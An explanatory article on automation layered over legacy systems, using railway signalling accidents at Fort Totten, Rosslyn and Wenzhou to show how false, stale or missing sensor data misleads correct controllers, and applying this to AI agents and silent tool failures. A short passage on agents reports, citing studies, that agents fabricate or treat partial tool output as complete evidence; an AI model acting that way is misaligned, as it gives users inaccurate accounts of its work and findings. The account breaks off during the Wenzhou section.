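# Adding Automation to Old Systems: Railway Signalling Failures, AI Agents and Faults in the Input Data

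## How a railway detects trains, and how a controller can be misled

A legacy system is an old system, still in daily use, that predates the automation its owners now want to add. Railways have many of them. Since the nineteenth century, signal engineers have added automatic equipment in layers, starting with circuits that detect trains, then devices that brake a train when its driver passes a red signal, and then computers that drive trains. Companies now do something similar when they connect AI models to databases and business software written years earlier for human users. In both cases, the new layer gets its information from the old one. If the old layer supplies false data in the proper form, the new layer can work as designed and still cause harm.

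### The control loop

Automatic control works as a loop. A sensor responds to a real state, such as a train on a stretch of track, and produces a report ("occupied"). A controller receives the report and chooses an action, such as ordering the following train to stop. The action changes the real state, and the sensor reports again.

The controller may be a person, a signalling computer or an AI model. The sensing layer is everything between the controller and the real state, usually including components such as wiring, amplifiers, databases, software interfaces and screens as well as sensors. An upstream failure is a fault in the sensing layer that gives false data to a working controller.

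Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) explains such failures through the controller's process model. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the process it controls. This model includes the current values of the important variables, the relationships that should hold among them, and the ways the process can change. A thermostat's model contains only the room temperature, the set temperature and perhaps a rule or two about heating. Air traffic control needs a far larger one. The controller updates its model from feedback and uses it to choose actions, because it has no other access to the process.

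A correct controller can take a dangerous action if its sensor gives a false report. Suppose a signalling computer allows full speed when the track ahead is clear and orders a stop when it is occupied. If a train is standing on the track but the sensor reports "clear", the computer applies its rule correctly and sends the next train forward at full speed. Let *x* be the real state of the track, *y* = *h*(*x*) the sensor's report and *a* = *f*(*y*) the computer's action. If an empty track and an occupied one produce the same *y*, they also produce the same *a*, however good *f* is. The computer can distinguish them only with further information, such as a memory of earlier reports or a second sensor.

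Leveson considers false feedback one of several reasons a process model can fail to match the process. Designers may also have built the model wrongly, the controller may update it wrongly, or nobody may have allowed for delays. Her classification of accidents also includes bad control rules and good commands that the equipment never carries out, so the sensing layer is not to blame for every accident. But she gives sensing particular weight, citing a principle of system theory that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

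### The track circuit

For most of their history, railways have detected trains with the track circuit, an electrical circuit through the rails that shows whether a stretch of track is occupied. William Robinson invented the basic version, and a railway first used it in 1872, according to *Automatic Train Control Technology*, an appendix to a 1976 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment.

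In the simplest track circuit, insulated joints in the rails separate one stretch of track from the next. A battery feeds the two rails at one end of the stretch, and a relay, an electromagnetic switch, connects them at the other. When no train is present, current flows from the battery along one rail, through the relay's coil and back along the other rail. The magnet holds up the moving part of the relay, which closes the contacts that light a green signal.

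When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect one rail to the other. Most of the current takes this easier path back to the battery (engineers say the train "shunts" the circuit), and too little reaches the coil, so the relay drops. Its contacts turn the green light off and the red one on. Once the last axle has left, the current reaches the coil again and the relay picks up.

The relay drops by gravity rather than by a spring, which could break. In each pair of contacts that closes when the relay is up, at least one contains carbon, so the two cannot weld together and hold the relay in the "clear" position. According to *Automatic Train Control Technology*, the chance of those contacts closing without power is so low that engineers treat it as zero.

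Electric railways need a more complex circuit, because the rails also carry the return current from the trains' motors. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (US National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2010) describes the one used on Washington's Metrorail. A transmitter fed a coded audio-frequency signal into the rails at one end of the section. Equipment at the other end picked it up and passed it to an electronic module, which filtered and amplified it. The module energised the relay only if the signal was strong enough and carried the right code. The principle is the same as in Robinson's circuit, but whether the section registers as clear now also depends on a signal-strength threshold that someone has to set.

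### Right-side and wrong-side failures

*Track circuits explained* (Network Rail, 2019) describes a track circuit as a device that detects the absence of a train. The track shows as "clear" only when current has travelled the whole length of the rails and back. If that current does not reach the relay, for whatever reason, the relay drops and the track shows as "occupied". A cut wire, flat battery, blown fuse or broken rail therefore has the same effect as a train. So does floodwater that lets current leak from rail to rail, because the leaked current does not reach the relay.

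When a track circuit wrongly reports a track as occupied, trains stop, so the system has failed into a safe state. This is called a right-side failure. A wrong-side failure leaves the system less safe than it should be, as when a track circuit reports an occupied track as clear. The entry *wrong-side failure* (2017) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as one that produces "a less restrictive condition for the movement of traffic than is appropriate".

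The fail-safe design protects well against loss of current, but much less well against current that reaches the relay when it should not. A wrong-side failure can happen without anything breaking. Rail Engineer's *Train detection* explains that a light film of rust on the rail or wheels can have enough electrical resistance to stop the axles from completing the short circuit. Current then still reaches the relay, which stays up even though a train is on the circuit. Light trains are the worst affected because they do not press hard enough to break through heavy rust. The article also warns that a wet track circuit needs retesting once it has dried out, or it may fail to detect trains, so repairing a harmless fault can leave a dangerous one. In 2009, trains collided at Fort Totten in Washington after a track circuit reported an occupied track as clear.

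A wrong-side failure is also harder to notice because traffic keeps moving, whereas a right-side failure stops trains and draws complaints within minutes. In *Strategic Risk Chapters Command, Control and Signalling*, the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (2025), notes that at many signal boxes a train the system has missed is noticed only if a signaller happens to look at the right part of a panel at the right moment. The regulator therefore suspects that the industry under-reports such events. Newer systems can raise an alert when track circuits change state in an impossible order.

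Some wrong-side failures do no damage because another part of the signalling catches them. The European Union Agency for Railways calls this a *Protected wrong side failure* (2023). BART, the metro of the San Francisco area, had added one such protection by the time of the 1976 study. Its computers kept a track circuit marked as occupied until a train was detected two circuits further on, even if the circuit had stopped detecting the train.

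Frequent right-side failures also create risk, even though the equipment fails safe. When these failures stop trains, railways switch to a degraded mode, a restricted way of operating used when nobody can trust the normal information. Staff authorise movements by hand and trains run slowly. The Office of Rail and Road regards this as inherently less reliable than normal working, because it depends on people following procedure and communicating well, with few engineering controls behind them.

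### From signals to trains without drivers

Block signalling turns reports from track circuits into instructions. Engineers divide the line into blocks, and the signalling keeps a following train out of any block that another train occupies. On a line with automatic speed commands, the block directly behind a train gets a command of zero. The next block back may get an intermediate speed, and the one behind that the same speed or a higher one. Each block is long enough for a train to slow to the commanded speed before leaving it. If one track circuit falsely reports an occupied block as clear, the zero command behind the hidden train is removed, and the speeds in the blocks further back may rise as well.

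Automatic train protection (ATP) is the part of train control that enforces safe speed and separation. It applies the brakes if the train goes too fast, even when a driver is doing all the driving. On Metrorail, ATP also failed safe, because a train that received no speed command, for any reason, treated the speed limit as zero.

Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within the limits that ATP sets. It accelerates, holds a speed and stops the train at the right point along the platform. Clumsy or late driving by ATO does not endanger anyone, as long as the ATP beneath it works correctly and receives accurate data.

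An international standard sorts railways into five grades of automation according to who is responsible for each task. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) reproduces the scheme, which is outlined below.

| Grade | Name | The system's part | The staff's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOA0 | On-sight | Controls the points (track switches) | The driver does the rest by looking ahead |
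| GOA1 | Non-automated | Secures the route, keeps trains apart, partly supervises speed | The driver drives, watches the track and works the doors |
| GOA2 | Semi-automated | Also ensures safe speed, and may accelerate and brake | A driver stays responsible for driving, track and doors |
| GOA3 | Driverless | Drives, and guards against obstacles and people on the track | Staff may work the doors, and deal with emergencies |
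| GOA4 | Unattended | Runs the whole journey, including entry into service | Control-centre staff may help in emergencies |

London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, corresponds roughly to GOA3. The regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, expects a technical system that replaces a person to be at least as safe as the person was. This is difficult because drivers also do things that no table of tasks lists. The regulator mentions that they notice track defects, failed infrastructure and severe weather. A driver at the front window is therefore a second source of information about the track, independent of the track circuit. A railway that removes the driver loses that source unless it puts something in its place.

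Communications-based train control (CBTC) changes how a railway detects trains. Trains report their own position by radio and receive limits in return. The current standard from the engineering association IEEE (2025) requires precise train location that is independent of track circuits, continuous two-way data links, and processors on the trains and beside the track. It makes ATP compulsory and ATO optional. CBTC's own positioning avoids the problem of rusty rails, but the computers beside the track still act on reports, which now come through positioning equipment, radio and a great deal of software.

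### Four forms of false input

False data can reach a controller in different forms, and a check that catches one of them may miss another.

The simplest input fault is a wrong value, one that is current and well formed but untrue. Examples include a relay that stays up under a train and an error in the data about a train's brakes. The European Train Control System, which provides ATP on main lines, needs data on each train's weight, length and braking capability. According to the Office of Rail and Road, understating the braking capability makes the train brake early, which reduces the line's capacity. If the figure is too high, ATP can no longer supervise speeds and stopping points safely, even though every part of it works. Freight trains are a particular concern because their make-up changes.

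An out-of-date value is hard to catch by inspection because it was once correct and still looks correct. Leveson gives an example from drinking water, where laboratory analysis of a sample is more accurate than a quick check of the chlorine level but takes longer. By the time the result arrives, people may already have drunk the water it describes. A train's radio report of its position goes out of date even sooner, and becomes dangerous if the reports stop and the computer keeps using the last one.

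When a value is missing, the controller may wrongly treat "no record" as "no train". Some train detection systems register a train as it enters a block and assume it is still there until it registers in the next. *Automatic Train Control Technology* points out that a power cut can erase this memory. Staff must then locate every train before service can safely resume, because a block with no recorded train may still be occupied. A conventional track circuit recovers by itself because the train's axles are still on the rails when the power returns, which keeps the relay down.

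Finally, a display may not match the actual state of the equipment. Leveson describes accidents in which operators ordered a valve to move and saw an indication that it had moved when it had not. The indicator was wired to show only whether the valve had power, not its position. The remedy is read-back, which means checking a command by reading the resulting state where it takes effect, in this case the valve's position. Railways have had the same problem in software. *Summary of learning*, by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2023), describes a signalling system in which a single point of failure affected both the loading of safety data and the display that staff relied on to see it. Such a display is not an independent channel, meaning a second source of information that does not share the first one's causes of failure.

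### AI agents and their tools

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. A tool is a program, database or interface that the agent can call; *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives file systems, databases and command shells as examples. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request for the stock level of a spare part. Ordinary software outside the model runs the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. An agent that orders spare parts cannot check the shelf itself, so it relies on the stock level its tools return. In the control loop, the agent is the controller. Its tools are part of the sensing layer when they return data, and they carry out the agent's actions when they send a payment or delete a file.

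Tools fail in two broad ways. A fault can be explicit, producing a sign such as an error message or a timeout, or silent, returning a value that is plausible, well formed and wrong. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of the problem, observed that most tool failures are silent, whereas a faulty request from the model often returns an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) calls the two kinds loud and quiet. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses "silent fault" for the cause and "silent API failure" for the response that reaches the agent. An API is an interface through which one program calls another.

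All four forms of false input also occur in the tools that AI agents use. A tool may return a wrong number. Kraishan mentions a cache, a store of recent answers, that returns an out-of-date value of the correct type. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, describes agents that treat partial output as complete evidence, which turns a minor limitation in the tool into a serious error in the conclusion. A tool that returns "saved" when it receives an order, before the order has been stored, has the software equivalent of the valve's wiring fault.

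Silent faults and wrong-side failures overlap, but they are different ideas. A broken wire in a track circuit is silent in the sense that it produces the same "occupied" signal as a real train. It is harmless because Robinson's circuit defaults to that safe state when current is lost. Few business databases have that property. If a search for a customer's unpaid invoices returns nothing, there may be none, or last night's import may have failed. An agent that assumes there are none will approve the customer's next order.

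## Washington, 2009: a track circuit that reported an occupied track as clear

If a track circuit on Washington's Metrorail lost its signal, it failed safe by reporting the track as occupied. On 22 June 2009, one circuit reported "clear" with a train standing on the track, because its receiver had picked up a signal that never passed through the rails and this kept its relay up. The next train hit the standing train at nearly 50 mph, close to Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The NTSB investigated for 13 months and traced the false signal component by component.

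### The collision

Trains 110, 214 and 112 were running close together, in that order, towards the city centre in the evening rush. Their track had 27 track circuits between Takoma and Fort Totten stations. The one that failed, B2-304, was 738 feet long. A Metrorail car is about 75 feet long, so a six-car train such as 214 took up about 450 feet and could stand entirely inside the circuit.

Metrorail's ATP sent speed commands through the rails, but only to track circuits that registered as occupied. A train that the circuit failed to detect therefore received no command, and its speed limit fell to zero. The train behind still received a speed command, based on the same false report that the track ahead was clear.

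The driver of train 214 was driving manually and had slowed several times for train 110. He entered track circuit B2-304 at about 25 mph, below his limit of 45 mph. The circuit stopped detecting the train, the speed limit dropped to zero, and the train stopped entirely inside the circuit. The driver thought the limit had dropped because train 110 was at the platform ahead, so he waited for it to rise again.

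Train 112 was running automatically. At 4:56:41 pm its speed command dropped to zero because the circuits ahead still registered train 214. The NTSB calculated that train 112 stopped at about 4:57:03. Its driver told the passengers there was a train in front. At 4:57:20 the command returned to 55 mph and the train accelerated by itself. It was still receiving that command about 48 seconds later, when it hit train 214.

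Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in. The driver had braked, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train from her. In a test with similar trains, part of the rear car came into view at 1,180 feet and the whole car only at 470 feet, which a train covers in about six seconds at 50 mph. If she had braked at that instant, she would still have hit train 214 at about 24 mph. If she had braked three seconds later, she would have hit it at about 44 mph. She had little reason to be suspicious earlier. On a crowded line, trains stop for the one in front and restart when it moves off, and hers seemed to be doing the same.

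The equipment that set the speed commands used only the current occupancies, not earlier ones or the commands it had already sent. Earlier occupancies would have shown that a train had entered B2-304 and that none had come out into the next circuit, B2-301. Under the rule that BART's computers already followed in 1976, the circuit behind B2-304 would have stayed marked as occupied until a train reached B2-301, which should have kept train 112 where it was. The rule has a drawback on a line with unreliable circuits, because a false "occupied" can also stay in memory after the fault has cleared.

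### How the false signal reached the relay

The electronics for B2-304 were in modules mounted side by side on metal racks in a control room at Fort Totten station. A transmitter module sent the coded signal by cable to an impedance bond, a device between the rails that feeds the signal into them. If no train shunted the signal, a second bond at the other end of the circuit returned it by cable to a receiver module in the same room.

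In June 2009 a signal reached B2-304's receiver without passing through the rails. The power transistors that amplify the transmitter's output were generating bursts of unwanted signal by themselves, a fault called parasitic oscillation. The bursts passed into the metal heat sinks, which carry heat away from the transistors, and from there into the frame of the module and the rack. They then travelled through the rack and a shared power supply to the module that held the receiver. A power amplifier in that module, which served the neighbouring track circuit, made the bursts strong enough for the receiver to energise the relay.

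The false signal carried the right code. The transistors oscillated only when the signal they were amplifying reached a certain strength, so the bursts of oscillation started and stopped in time with the genuine coded signal. A code protects a receiver against signals from the wrong transmitter, but it gave no protection here because the false signal came from the correct transmitter, though by the wrong route.

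Most of the equipment passed its tests. When investigators reached the control room, B2-304's relay was still up, even though both wrecked trains were on the track. They found that this relay, 14 other safety-critical relays and both impedance bonds were all within specification. General Railway Signal (GRS), which Alstom later acquired, had built the modules. Alstom knew that such modules could oscillate continuously, but considered that harmless. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had tested them for oscillation in pulses, either at the factory or on installation. The manufacturer's maintenance instructions called for voltage and frequency measurements that would not have revealed the pulses.

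Transmitter power also affected whether the circuit detected trains. B2-304 failed to detect them with its transmitter at 55 percent power, the setting on the day of the accident. When investigators raised the power to 60 percent or lowered it to 30, the oscillation no longer caused a loss of detection. Other modules began to oscillate sometimes after an increase in power and sometimes after a reduction. Neither raising nor lowering the power was therefore reliably safe, and a good result at one setting was little guide to the result at another.

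### Five days without a crash

Track circuit B2-304 had failed to detect almost every train since the morning of 17 June. On Metrorail's usual timetable, more than 1,000 trains would have crossed it by the afternoon of the collision.

They got through because they were moving fast enough to coast into the next circuit, B2-301. As each train entered the faulty circuit, its speed command fell to zero and it began to slow. Once it reached B2-301, which detected it, the speed commands returned and it continued normally. At a steady 45 mph, a six-car train is wholly inside a 738-foot circuit for little more than four seconds. For the rest of its passage, its front or rear is on a neighbouring circuit that can detect it. The drivers saw their speed commands drop to zero and return, but this happened often enough on Metrorail that none of them reported it.

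Train 214 was moving too slowly to coast out of the circuit. Its driver was breaking a rule by driving manually in the rush hour because he did not trust the automatic system to stop at the right point along the platform. The NTSB linked his low speed to the stop inside the circuit, but it did not blame manual driving for the circuit's failure to detect the train. The circuit missed trains in either mode, and congestion could have slowed an automatic train just as much. For five days, without anyone knowing, the line had depended on trains entering the circuit fast enough to coast out of it.

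### Was the new part to blame?

The failures began straight after the night of 16 to 17 June, when a crew replaced the GRS impedance bond at B2-304's transmitter end with one from another manufacturer, Union Switch & Signal. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metrorail, was replacing GRS equipment at selected locations because it was ageing and spare parts had become unavailable. It installed the new bonds first and the new modules later. Fort Totten's modules were due for replacement in the week of the collision.

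It was therefore natural to suspect the new bond. Its resistive impedance was 132.6 ohms, against 140.6 for the old one. Alstom had warned its customers in writing in 2004 against combining its components with other companies' products. WMATA technicians told investigators that trouble usually followed when crews installed these bonds.

The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the mixture of parts did not cause the accident. Its most direct evidence was that the modules kept oscillating after investigators disconnected the new bonds and substituted a simulated load.

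The circuit's own history suggests the same. Its receiver-end bond had been a Union Switch & Signal unit since December 2007, and for the next 18 months the circuit, though unreliable in other ways, kept detecting trains. That bond was also the transmitter bond for the circuit behind, B2-312, so B2-312 combined the two makes as well. After the collision, investigators tested each circuit by laying a shunt, a 0.06-ohm electrical connection that imitates a train's axle, across the rails at three points. B2-312 and the four circuits before it detected the shunt at all three points. B2-304 detected it at the transmitter end, only intermittently at the receiver end and not at all in the middle, where it failed to detect even a plain wire with almost no resistance.

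Between late October and December 2009, technicians tested 1,482 track circuits across Metrorail. They found the Fort Totten type of oscillation in both the transmitter and receiver modules of 82 circuits. All 82 had GRS bonds and GRS modules, although some of those parts may have been later replacements of the same make. Eight of the 82 had oscillation strong enough for WMATA to require a correction.

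Another argument in the report is weaker. WMATA had already combined GRS modules with high-current bonds from Union Switch & Signal in 26 circuits, and none had shown a problem with train detection. But if only eight of 1,482 circuits needed correcting, a sample of 26 would probably include none of those eight, whatever bonds it had.

After fitting the new bond, the crew had to raise the transmitter power from 30 to 55 percent before the relay would pick up. That was well within the equipment's design range, and the NTSB found that it would have been harmless in a module that did not oscillate. The installation triggered a fault already in the old electronics, and any other permitted change of power might have done the same.

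### Rosslyn, 2005, and the two checks that followed

WMATA had seen this kind of failure four years earlier. On 7 June 2005 a controller sent a train the wrong way at Rosslyn station, and trains backed up in the tunnel behind it. One stopped in the middle of a 900-foot track circuit, C2-111, which failed to detect it. The next train was running automatically. Its driver noticed that it was not slowing down and stopped it about 50 feet short of the first, by his own estimate. When the first train moved off, the second moved forward into the same circuit and was not detected either. The driver of a third train used the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet short of the second.

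In both cases a driver looking out of the front window provided the independent check that the signalling lacked. At Fort Totten the curve left the driver too little time to do this.

Nobody told WMATA's signal engineers about the near-collisions. About an hour and a half later, one of them overheard a remark about emergency braking in the tunnel. He and two colleagues went through the computer data and found that the system had lost track of the trains. They immediately restricted that section of line to one train at a time. They suspected a fault between two cables that ran side by side, but when they cut a tie holding the cables together, the circuit began to work again and they could not complete the test. WMATA replaced every component of the circuit without establishing the cause.

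One engineer kept the old modules in his office. He had used an oscilloscope and noticed noise on the peaks of the signal, but his spectrum analyser only went up to 100 kilohertz, too low to show parasitic oscillation. In August 2009 investigators tested the same modules with better equipment and found oscillation like that at Fort Totten. Stored data showed that C2-111 had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, when the records began.

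Rosslyn did lead to two useful checks, the first of which was a better shunt test. WMATA's standard procedure, dating from 1982, used one shunt placed ten feet inside the transmitter end of the circuit. The engineers had learned that a faulty circuit could detect a shunt at its ends but miss one in the middle, so on 19 June 2005 WMATA issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle as well. A second bulletin, in October 2006, required tests at three points whenever a crew fitted a Union Switch & Signal bond to a GRS circuit.

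The bulletins either did not reach the people who did the work or did not change how they did it. Investigators interviewed five technicians and a supervisor, and none of them knew about the 2005 requirement. The supervisor had heard of the 2006 bulletin but thought it applied to a different kind of bond. The form for recording the tests had boxes for the two ends of the circuit but none for the middle. After a collision in 1996, the NTSB had asked WMATA to make staff sign for such notices, and WMATA had adopted a rule requiring this. It kept the signatures for only two years, so by 2009 it could not show who had received each bulletin.

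The second check was a piece of software, the loss-of-shunt tool, which searched the stored occupancy data for impossible sequences. It used what WMATA called the 3-second rule. When the front of a train crosses into the next circuit, that circuit becomes occupied. The circuit behind should become clear only when the last axle has left it, which happens after the train has moved forward by its own length. For a train of length *L* at speed *v*, the interval is therefore

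*t* = *L* / *v*

A four-car train is about 300 feet long. At the Red Line's speed limit of 59 mph, or 86.5 feet per second, it takes about 3.5 seconds to pass a given point. If a circuit clears less than three seconds after the next one becomes occupied, either the train was speeding or the circuit stopped detecting it while part of it was still there.

The rule needs no new sensors, but it misses some failures. A six-car train moving at 25 mph takes about 12 seconds to leave a circuit, so a circuit that stops detecting it after five seconds does not break the rule. And if a train stops inside a faulty circuit, it never reaches the next one, so the software has no interval to measure. The rule could not have caught the loss of train 214, but it should have found many violations among the trains that crossed B2-304 during the previous five days.

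The engineers ran the tool every week at first. After about a year they handed it to the maintenance department and advised running it once a month on three hours of peak traffic. Managers later said that this was happening, but a WMATA superintendent could find no records of it. A monthly check would have had about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days before the collision. It would have been much more likely to catch B1-245, a circuit south of Fort Totten that repeatedly failed to detect trains from December 2007. Crews adjusted that circuit and changed its bonds several times, once reinstalling the original GRS bond, but the failures continued until WMATA replaced the GRS modules in August 2009.

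### Warnings in the week of the collision

B2-304 kept switching between clear and occupied with no train near it from the night the crew fitted the new bond. Signal staff call this bobbing, and it continued after the crew replaced a circuit card. The crew leader told investigators that she had tested the circuit with shunts at three points and that it had detected the first train of the morning, but the recorded data show that it missed that train. The NTSB inferred from its own shunt tests that the crew had not tested the middle of the circuit.

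She reported the bobbing before her crew went off duty, and the maintenance control centre opened a work order at 6:50 am on 17 June. Nobody had acted on it by the time of the collision. Managers followed up faults from a list of incident tickets, and this work order had no ticket. In the same five days, staff completed 48 other work orders. According to the superintendent, most of them concerned faults that kept controllers from setting routes for trains, and work that affected train movements took priority.

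A second crew came close to finding the fault during a routine inspection within about a day of the installation. They did not know about the work order. They placed one shunt near the transmitter end, the only place where B2-304 still worked reliably, so the circuit passed. The circuit was bobbing again afterwards, but they took the test result to mean that it was safe.

On its own, bobbing is a right-side failure, which helps explain why staff gave it low priority. But a relay that moves when no train has passed no longer reflects the real state of the track, so its "clear" reading is no more reliable than its "occupied" reading. WMATA later added a warning to its test procedure that a bobbing circuit cannot pass until someone has found and corrected the cause.

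Software in the operations control centre could detect both kinds of false report because, unlike the equipment that set the speed commands, it followed trains from circuit to circuit. It raised an alarm if a circuit showed as occupied with no train near it, or as clear when a train should have been there. Metrorail's circuits set off about 5,000 alarms of the first kind each week and 3,000 of the second, together about one every 76 seconds. About 100 of the system's 3,000 circuits accounted for most of them. WMATA had therefore classed both kinds as minor, so the software acknowledged and deleted an alarm by itself if no controller did so within 60 seconds. It handled B2-304's alarms this way for five days.

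When bobbing made neighbouring circuits falsely show as occupied together, the software also drew a false train on the controllers' screens. To keep the screens usable, it deleted any train whose circuits had all been clear for 30 seconds, without raising an alarm. It created and deleted more than 1,000 false trains a week.

This software could not distinguish a real train on a circuit that had failed to detect it from a false one. At 4:57:38 pm, half a minute before the collision, it removed the label for train 214 from the screen. A second later the display placed train 112 two circuits ahead of its real position. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to foresee the collision. They had no direct control over the speed commands in any case.

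### The official findings and a systems analysis

The NTSB named two probable causes. One was the failure of the track circuit modules, which made the train control system stop detecting train 214 and send speed commands to train 112. The other was WMATA's failure to make sure staff across the system used the improved shunt test developed after Rosslyn. Contributing factors included WMATA's lack of a safety culture, its poor monitoring of the train control system, the gap in the manufacturer's maintenance plan, and weak oversight by outside bodies and WMATA's own board. Three days after the collision, a committee presentation to the board covered injuries on escalators and in car parks, but not progress on unfinished corrective plans from earlier safety audits, including two plans that came from Rosslyn.

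In the MIT thesis *Designing Highly Automated Safety-Critical Railway System and its Organization* (2019), Odajima analysed the accident with STAMP, Leveson's method of treating safety as a problem of control. Analysts using STAMP examine not just failed parts but also the people and organisations meant to keep a system within safe limits, and ask why each acted as it did. Odajima concluded from this accident and a 2015 derailment that there were causal factors at every level, from the equipment and the engineers to management, auditors and policy makers. The official findings already include much of this, but the thesis puts more emphasis on how such a system can gradually become unsafe.

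Metrorail's history fits that account well. C2-111 had been failing to detect some trains for at least 16 years before anyone noticed. WMATA ran the tool written to find such failures weekly, then monthly, after which the records no longer mention it. As weeks passed in which thousands of alarms led to no accident, it became easier to treat the next ones as routine. Odajima also warns that redundancy added for reliability does not fix errors of design or coordination. WMATA had a better test, a working detection tool and a display that flagged the faulty circuit, and all of them failed for organisational reasons.

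The investigation produced 23 new recommendations, 15 of them for WMATA, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to WMATA's general manager. The NTSB recommended that WMATA remove every GRS module of the affected generation, check that staff understood and acted on technical bulletins, and set up a way for employees to report hazards without being punished. It also recommended analysing every foreseeable way the system could fail to detect a train. A 1980 study of possible collisions, made for WMATA, had left out faults in the train control equipment.

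WMATA's test procedure required action only when the oscillation in a receiver rose above 400 millivolts, so WMATA corrected eight circuits and left the other 74 in service. The NTSB, however, regarded any continuing oscillation of this kind as an unacceptable risk. The NTSB's position is easier to defend because the Fort Totten modules had responded unpredictably to a change of power.

Three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged WMATA to check its occupancy data in real time and to stop or slow trains whenever a circuit failed to detect one. WMATA first switched all its trains to manual driving and began running the loss-of-shunt tool twice a day. It then began developing a new version that accounted for the length of each train and circuit. By 2010 an experimental system could e-mail an engineer within minutes of a lost detection. Train 112 had crashed only 48 seconds after restarting,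 so an e-mail would have come too late. WMATA was also considering a direct link that would cut off the speed commands around a suspect circuit, but said that this would require extensive design, installation and testing.

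## Wenzhou, 2011: track data after the equipment failed

On the evening of 23 July 2011, near Wenzhou in eastern China, high-speed train D301 ran into the back of train D3115, killing 40 people. The signalling had failed to register D3115 because of a fault in the equipment that collected the track circuits' reports. At Fort Totten, old electronics failed after a crew fitted a new part. The Wenzhou line had opened only in 2009, with new signalling, so worn components and a mixture of old and new equipment don't complicate the explanation of its sensing fault.

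### From the track circuit to the train

In *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, Li, Tang and colleagues use the official accident report, ministry documents and interviews with railway experts to describe the path of the data. The track circuits' reports pass through an input board, called the PIO board, to a piece of equipment called the "train control centre". This equipment works out where trains may go and converts the result into signal codes. A computer on each train picks up the codes through the track and treats them as its permission to move. Dispatchers in Shanghai followed the trains on a separate display.

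The train control centre for this stretch, at Wenzhou South station, was an LKD2-T1. Li and colleagues give its safety integrity level as 4, the highest of the four grades for safety functions. Its weak point was the unit that collected its data, which the official report found was more vulnerable to environmental interference, as cited by Cai and Wu (2013) in *A Realtime Train Safety and Collision Prevention System*. They add that such units often process data from low-integrity equipment before passing it to high-integrity equipment.

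### What the equipment did after the fuse blew

Severe lightning struck the area between 7:27 and 7:34 pm and blew a fuse in the LKD2-T1. This appears to have disabled train detection, according to Railway Gazette's summary of the official report, and a signal showed a false green. D3115 did not reach Yongjia, the last station before the affected stretch, until 7:51. The section where it later stopped was probably empty when the fuse blew, so "clear" was probably correct at that moment. The signal was still green when D3115 was standing in that section, about 45 minutes after the severe lightning had ended.

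The LKD2-T1 most likely went on using occupancy data it had collected before the failure. Five days after the collision, An Lusheng, the new head of the Shanghai Railway Bureau, said that the system had "failed to turn a green light to red", according to Railway Gazette. *Wenzhou rail disaster essay*, MCLC's copy of a New Yorker article, reports that the blown fuse froze the signal on green. Neither statement proves that the equipment kept using old data, because software that read missing data as "clear" would have produced the same signal. Either design is unsafe because losing the data can leave the signal at green, whereas a simple track circuit indicates "occupied" when it loses current.

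Cai and Wu trace the fault to software that did not fail safe in abnormal conditions, and they blame incomplete testing. The order of steps in a test matters, because if engineers remove the fuse while a simulated train is on the track, the equipment keeps reporting "occupied" and appears to fail safe. To find the fault, they have to remove the fuse while the track is empty and then add the train.

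Han (2012), reporting the official findings, wrote that the developer of the LKD2-T1, a Beijing research institute, had not set up a formal team for it or assessed it comprehensively. The Ministry of Railways then allowed the equipment to be installed at Wenzhou South before it had been tested sufficiently. Dong (2012), in an MIT thesis on the accident, found that the railway's safety requirements were vague and that nobody had analysed the hazards systematically. The new equipment avoided the problems of age, but it had no long service record that might have exposed a design fault.

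### Why a held value is dangerous

A working controller always acts on slightly old data. If it collected a report at time *s* and uses it at time *t*, the report's age is

*t* − *s*

Normally *s* keeps moving forward and the age stays small. If collection stops and the controller keeps the last report, *s* stays fixed and the age grows, but the value "clear" looks the same at any age. Data from before the fuse blew would have been roughly 50 minutes old when D3115 stopped at about 8:21 pm.

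Time stamps would have shown that the track data was out of date. If the input board had attached the time of collection to every report, the train control centre could have treated any section as occupied once its latest report was more than five seconds old. The false green would then have turned red within seconds of the failure, before either train reached Yongjia. D301 could not have received a normal signal to enter the section. Staff would have had to find the fault or authorise each train to proceed with special precautions.

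For an expiry rule to work, the input board would have had to record when it read the track circuit, because an old value would have looked fresh if a later component had stamped it with the current time. A very short age limit would stop trains whenever a few messages were late, and each stop would push staff into a degraded mode with its own risks, while a long limit would leave time for a train to enter the section unseen. An expiry rule would not have helped at Fort Totten, where the false report was current.

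Keeping old data can also be a safety measure if the value kept is "occupied", as in BART's computers. But if a system loses contact with a track circuit and keeps the value "clear", it can fail to detect a train that arrives later.

Another accident involving a held value happened at Shin-Sugita station in Japan, where a train set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track, injuring 17 of its 25 passengers. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2021) concluded that the train's motor controller had very probably used a direction stored in memory, and linked this to the cable that carried the direction command. The stored direction had presumably been correct for the train's previous trip.

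### Red on three circuits, green on the fourth

At Wenzhou South, the technician Zang Kai noticed that three neighbouring track circuits were malfunctioning. A red light on the display could mean a train or a failed circuit. A fourth faulty circuit showed green, so Zang missed it. China Real Time Report's *Wenzhou's Black Box* (2011), a Wall Street Journal account of the official report, adds that engineers soon repaired the first three circuits but told nobody.

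The dispatcher in Shanghai, Zhang Hua, therefore still expected trouble when D3115 left Yongjia. He told its driver, He Li, to switch to visual running ("on sight" mode) if he met red lights and to stay below 20 km/h. In this mode, a train may enter a section that another train could already occupy, so the driver has to look out for it.

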